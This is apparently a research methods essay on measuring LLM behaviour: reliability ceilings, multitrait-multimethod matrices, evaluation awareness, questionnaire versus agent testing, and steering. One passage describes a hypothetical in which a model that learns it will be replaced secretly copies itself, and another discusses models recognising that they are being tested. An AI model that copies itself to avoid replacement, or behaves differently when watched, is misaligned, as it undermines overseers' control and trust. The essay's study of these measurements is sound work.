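When the auditor gives a score and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict, which grader does better depends on whether the label is exposure or manifestation. When both give the same form of output, they are statistically indistinguishable on exposure, and the judge is clearly better on manifestation. The apparent reversal therefore came partly from the form of the output, because a yes-or-no verdict cannot rank replies that receive the same verdict. The choice of label still shifts the gap between the graders by about 0.2 in every row. Rescaling AUROC would not remove this interaction, because the auditor always does better on exposure than on manifestation, and the judge always does the reverse.

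The manifestation label came from another automatic judge, so the frontier judge's advantage may partly reflect agreement between similar models. Shin acknowledges this and considers human labels the decisive next step. The choice of label also matters in steering studies, because a grader may be able to tell which replies came from a steered model without detecting the intended behavior.

### Reliability and several methods at once

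Two readouts may correlate weakly just because each is noisy. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that is not random error, and one can estimate it by correlating repeated measurements. If the errors of two measures are independent, the highest correlation they can be expected to show is

ceiling = √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 can be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.55, even if both measure exactly the same thing. Gringras estimates the reliability of a combined score from the four safety benchmarks at 0.251. If that estimate is right, the score could not be expected to correlate above 0.50 with even a perfect measure of safety. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

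Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Only 1 of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant, and they conclude that evaluation awareness is not a single trait. But with 32 to 36 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant. Two measures with reliabilities of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.6 would be expected to have an observed correlation of only 0.3, which is below that threshold.

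The only strong correlation, −0.79, is between recognition of evaluation transcripts and how much the framing of harmful requests changes a model's behavior. By the formula, each measure probably has a reliability of at least 0.62. Noise in the recognition measure is therefore unlikely to explain its near-zero correlation (−0.11) with the signal that probes found in the activations, though noise in the probe measure might.

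Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods, and should agree more than measures of different traits do. This invented example gives correlations across 50 models, with reliabilities on the diagonal.

| | Sycophancy, letters | Refusal, letters | Sycophancy, free text | Refusal, free text |
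|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, letters | 0.95 | | | |
| Refusal, letters | 0.70 | 0.95 | | |
| Sycophancy, free text | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | |
| Refusal, free text | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The two measures of sycophancy correlate at 0.25, far below their ceiling of 0.75, while sycophancy and refusal correlate at 0.70 when both are measured with letter answers. The letter scores seem to reflect how models handle multiple choice more than they reflect either trait. Adding more formats to a study of sycophancy alone would not have shown this, because the comparison requires a second trait measured in the same format.

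### When disagreement is not an error

Two readouts can also disagree because the model behaves differently in the two situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a questionnaire and an agent's task differ in their inputs, possible actions, interactions with the environment and internal processing. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to work out that it will be replaced from an email mixed in with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and office chat, and it could copy itself without anyone raising the question.

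On this view, both results can be accurate, but it is a mistake to treat the questionnaire as a measure of what the agent would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that whether questionnaire answers carry over to agents is an open empirical question. To answer it, researchers would need to vary the features separately, for instance by keeping the realistic documents but asking for a forced choice.

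Varying prompt format and context independently can show when format has misled researchers. Nayan and colleagues did this with 5,733 prompts that combined benchmark-like or casual wording with an evaluation or deployment context. Gemma 2 9B had recognized evaluation transcripts with an AUROC of 0.676, but its AUROC fell to 0.508 on these prompts. It classified nearly all benchmark-format prompts as evaluations, even when the context was deployment. Its earlier score seems to have come largely from recognizing the format.

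### Sensitivity, decodability and control

A study that crosses readouts still needs different kinds of evidence about the model's internals. The variable in *Representation Without Control* is whether a gain or loss is still open or already settled. People tend to take more risks after an open loss than after a settled one. The paper separates three properties: whether the model's behavior changes with the variable (sensitivity), whether a researcher can read the variable from the activations (decodability), and whether changing the activations changes the behavior (causal control).

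The 25 models tested responded differently to settled and open losses, but unlike people, they bet more after settled losses. In Gemma 3 4B, a direction at layer 18 ranked the settled version above the open one in 91.1% of held-out pairs, and in 80.6% of the pairs about gambling and investment. Steering along that direction barely changed the model's bets, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the steering was positive or negative, and the median change was zero.

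The evidence for sensitivity and decodability is good, but the failure of control is less certain because the positive control was weak. In that test, the researchers asked Gemma to classify each case as settled or open. Steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. The steering may have been too weak or applied in the wrong place. The researchers reply that even weak steering should have opposite effects in opposite directions, but noise can hide both effects if the steering is weak enough.

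The readout also lost information. About a quarter of the 648 prompts gave no usable comparison, partly because steering disrupted the required format of two whole numbers. Comparing the logits of different bets would have been more sensitive.

### Matching the readout to the claim

The best readout depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Suitable readout | What it leaves open |
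|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: this component contributes to the answer | Difference between the logits of two matched answers, with each logit also reported separately | Whether users would see a different answer |
| Capability: the model can do this | Best result across several ways of asking, with reasoning allowed and enough room to finish | How often the model does it unprompted |
| Typical behavior: the model usually does this | Share of complete replies, sampled at the settings people will use | Whether rare exceptions exist |
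| Rare behavior: the model almost never does this | Many samples per prompt, with an upper limit on the rate | What happens with other prompts or settings |

When researchers test whether a model has a capability, one clear success that guessing cannot explain is stronger evidence than several failures, because each failure may come from the way they asked. This weighting does not suit measurements of typical behavior, because choosing the most favorable prompt would bias the result.

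If a behavior never appears in n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 replies without it rule out rates above roughly 0.3% for that prompt. The probability of one particular harmful reply gives only a lower limit on the rate of harmful replies, because the model could express the same content in other words.

Some claims need more than one readout. A paper might cite a drop of 3 in the relevant logit difference on every prompt as evidence that a steering vector removes a dangerous behavior. The drop is good evidence about the mechanism, but it would reduce a 1% chance of the behavior only to about 0.05%, or about five dangerous replies in every 10,000.
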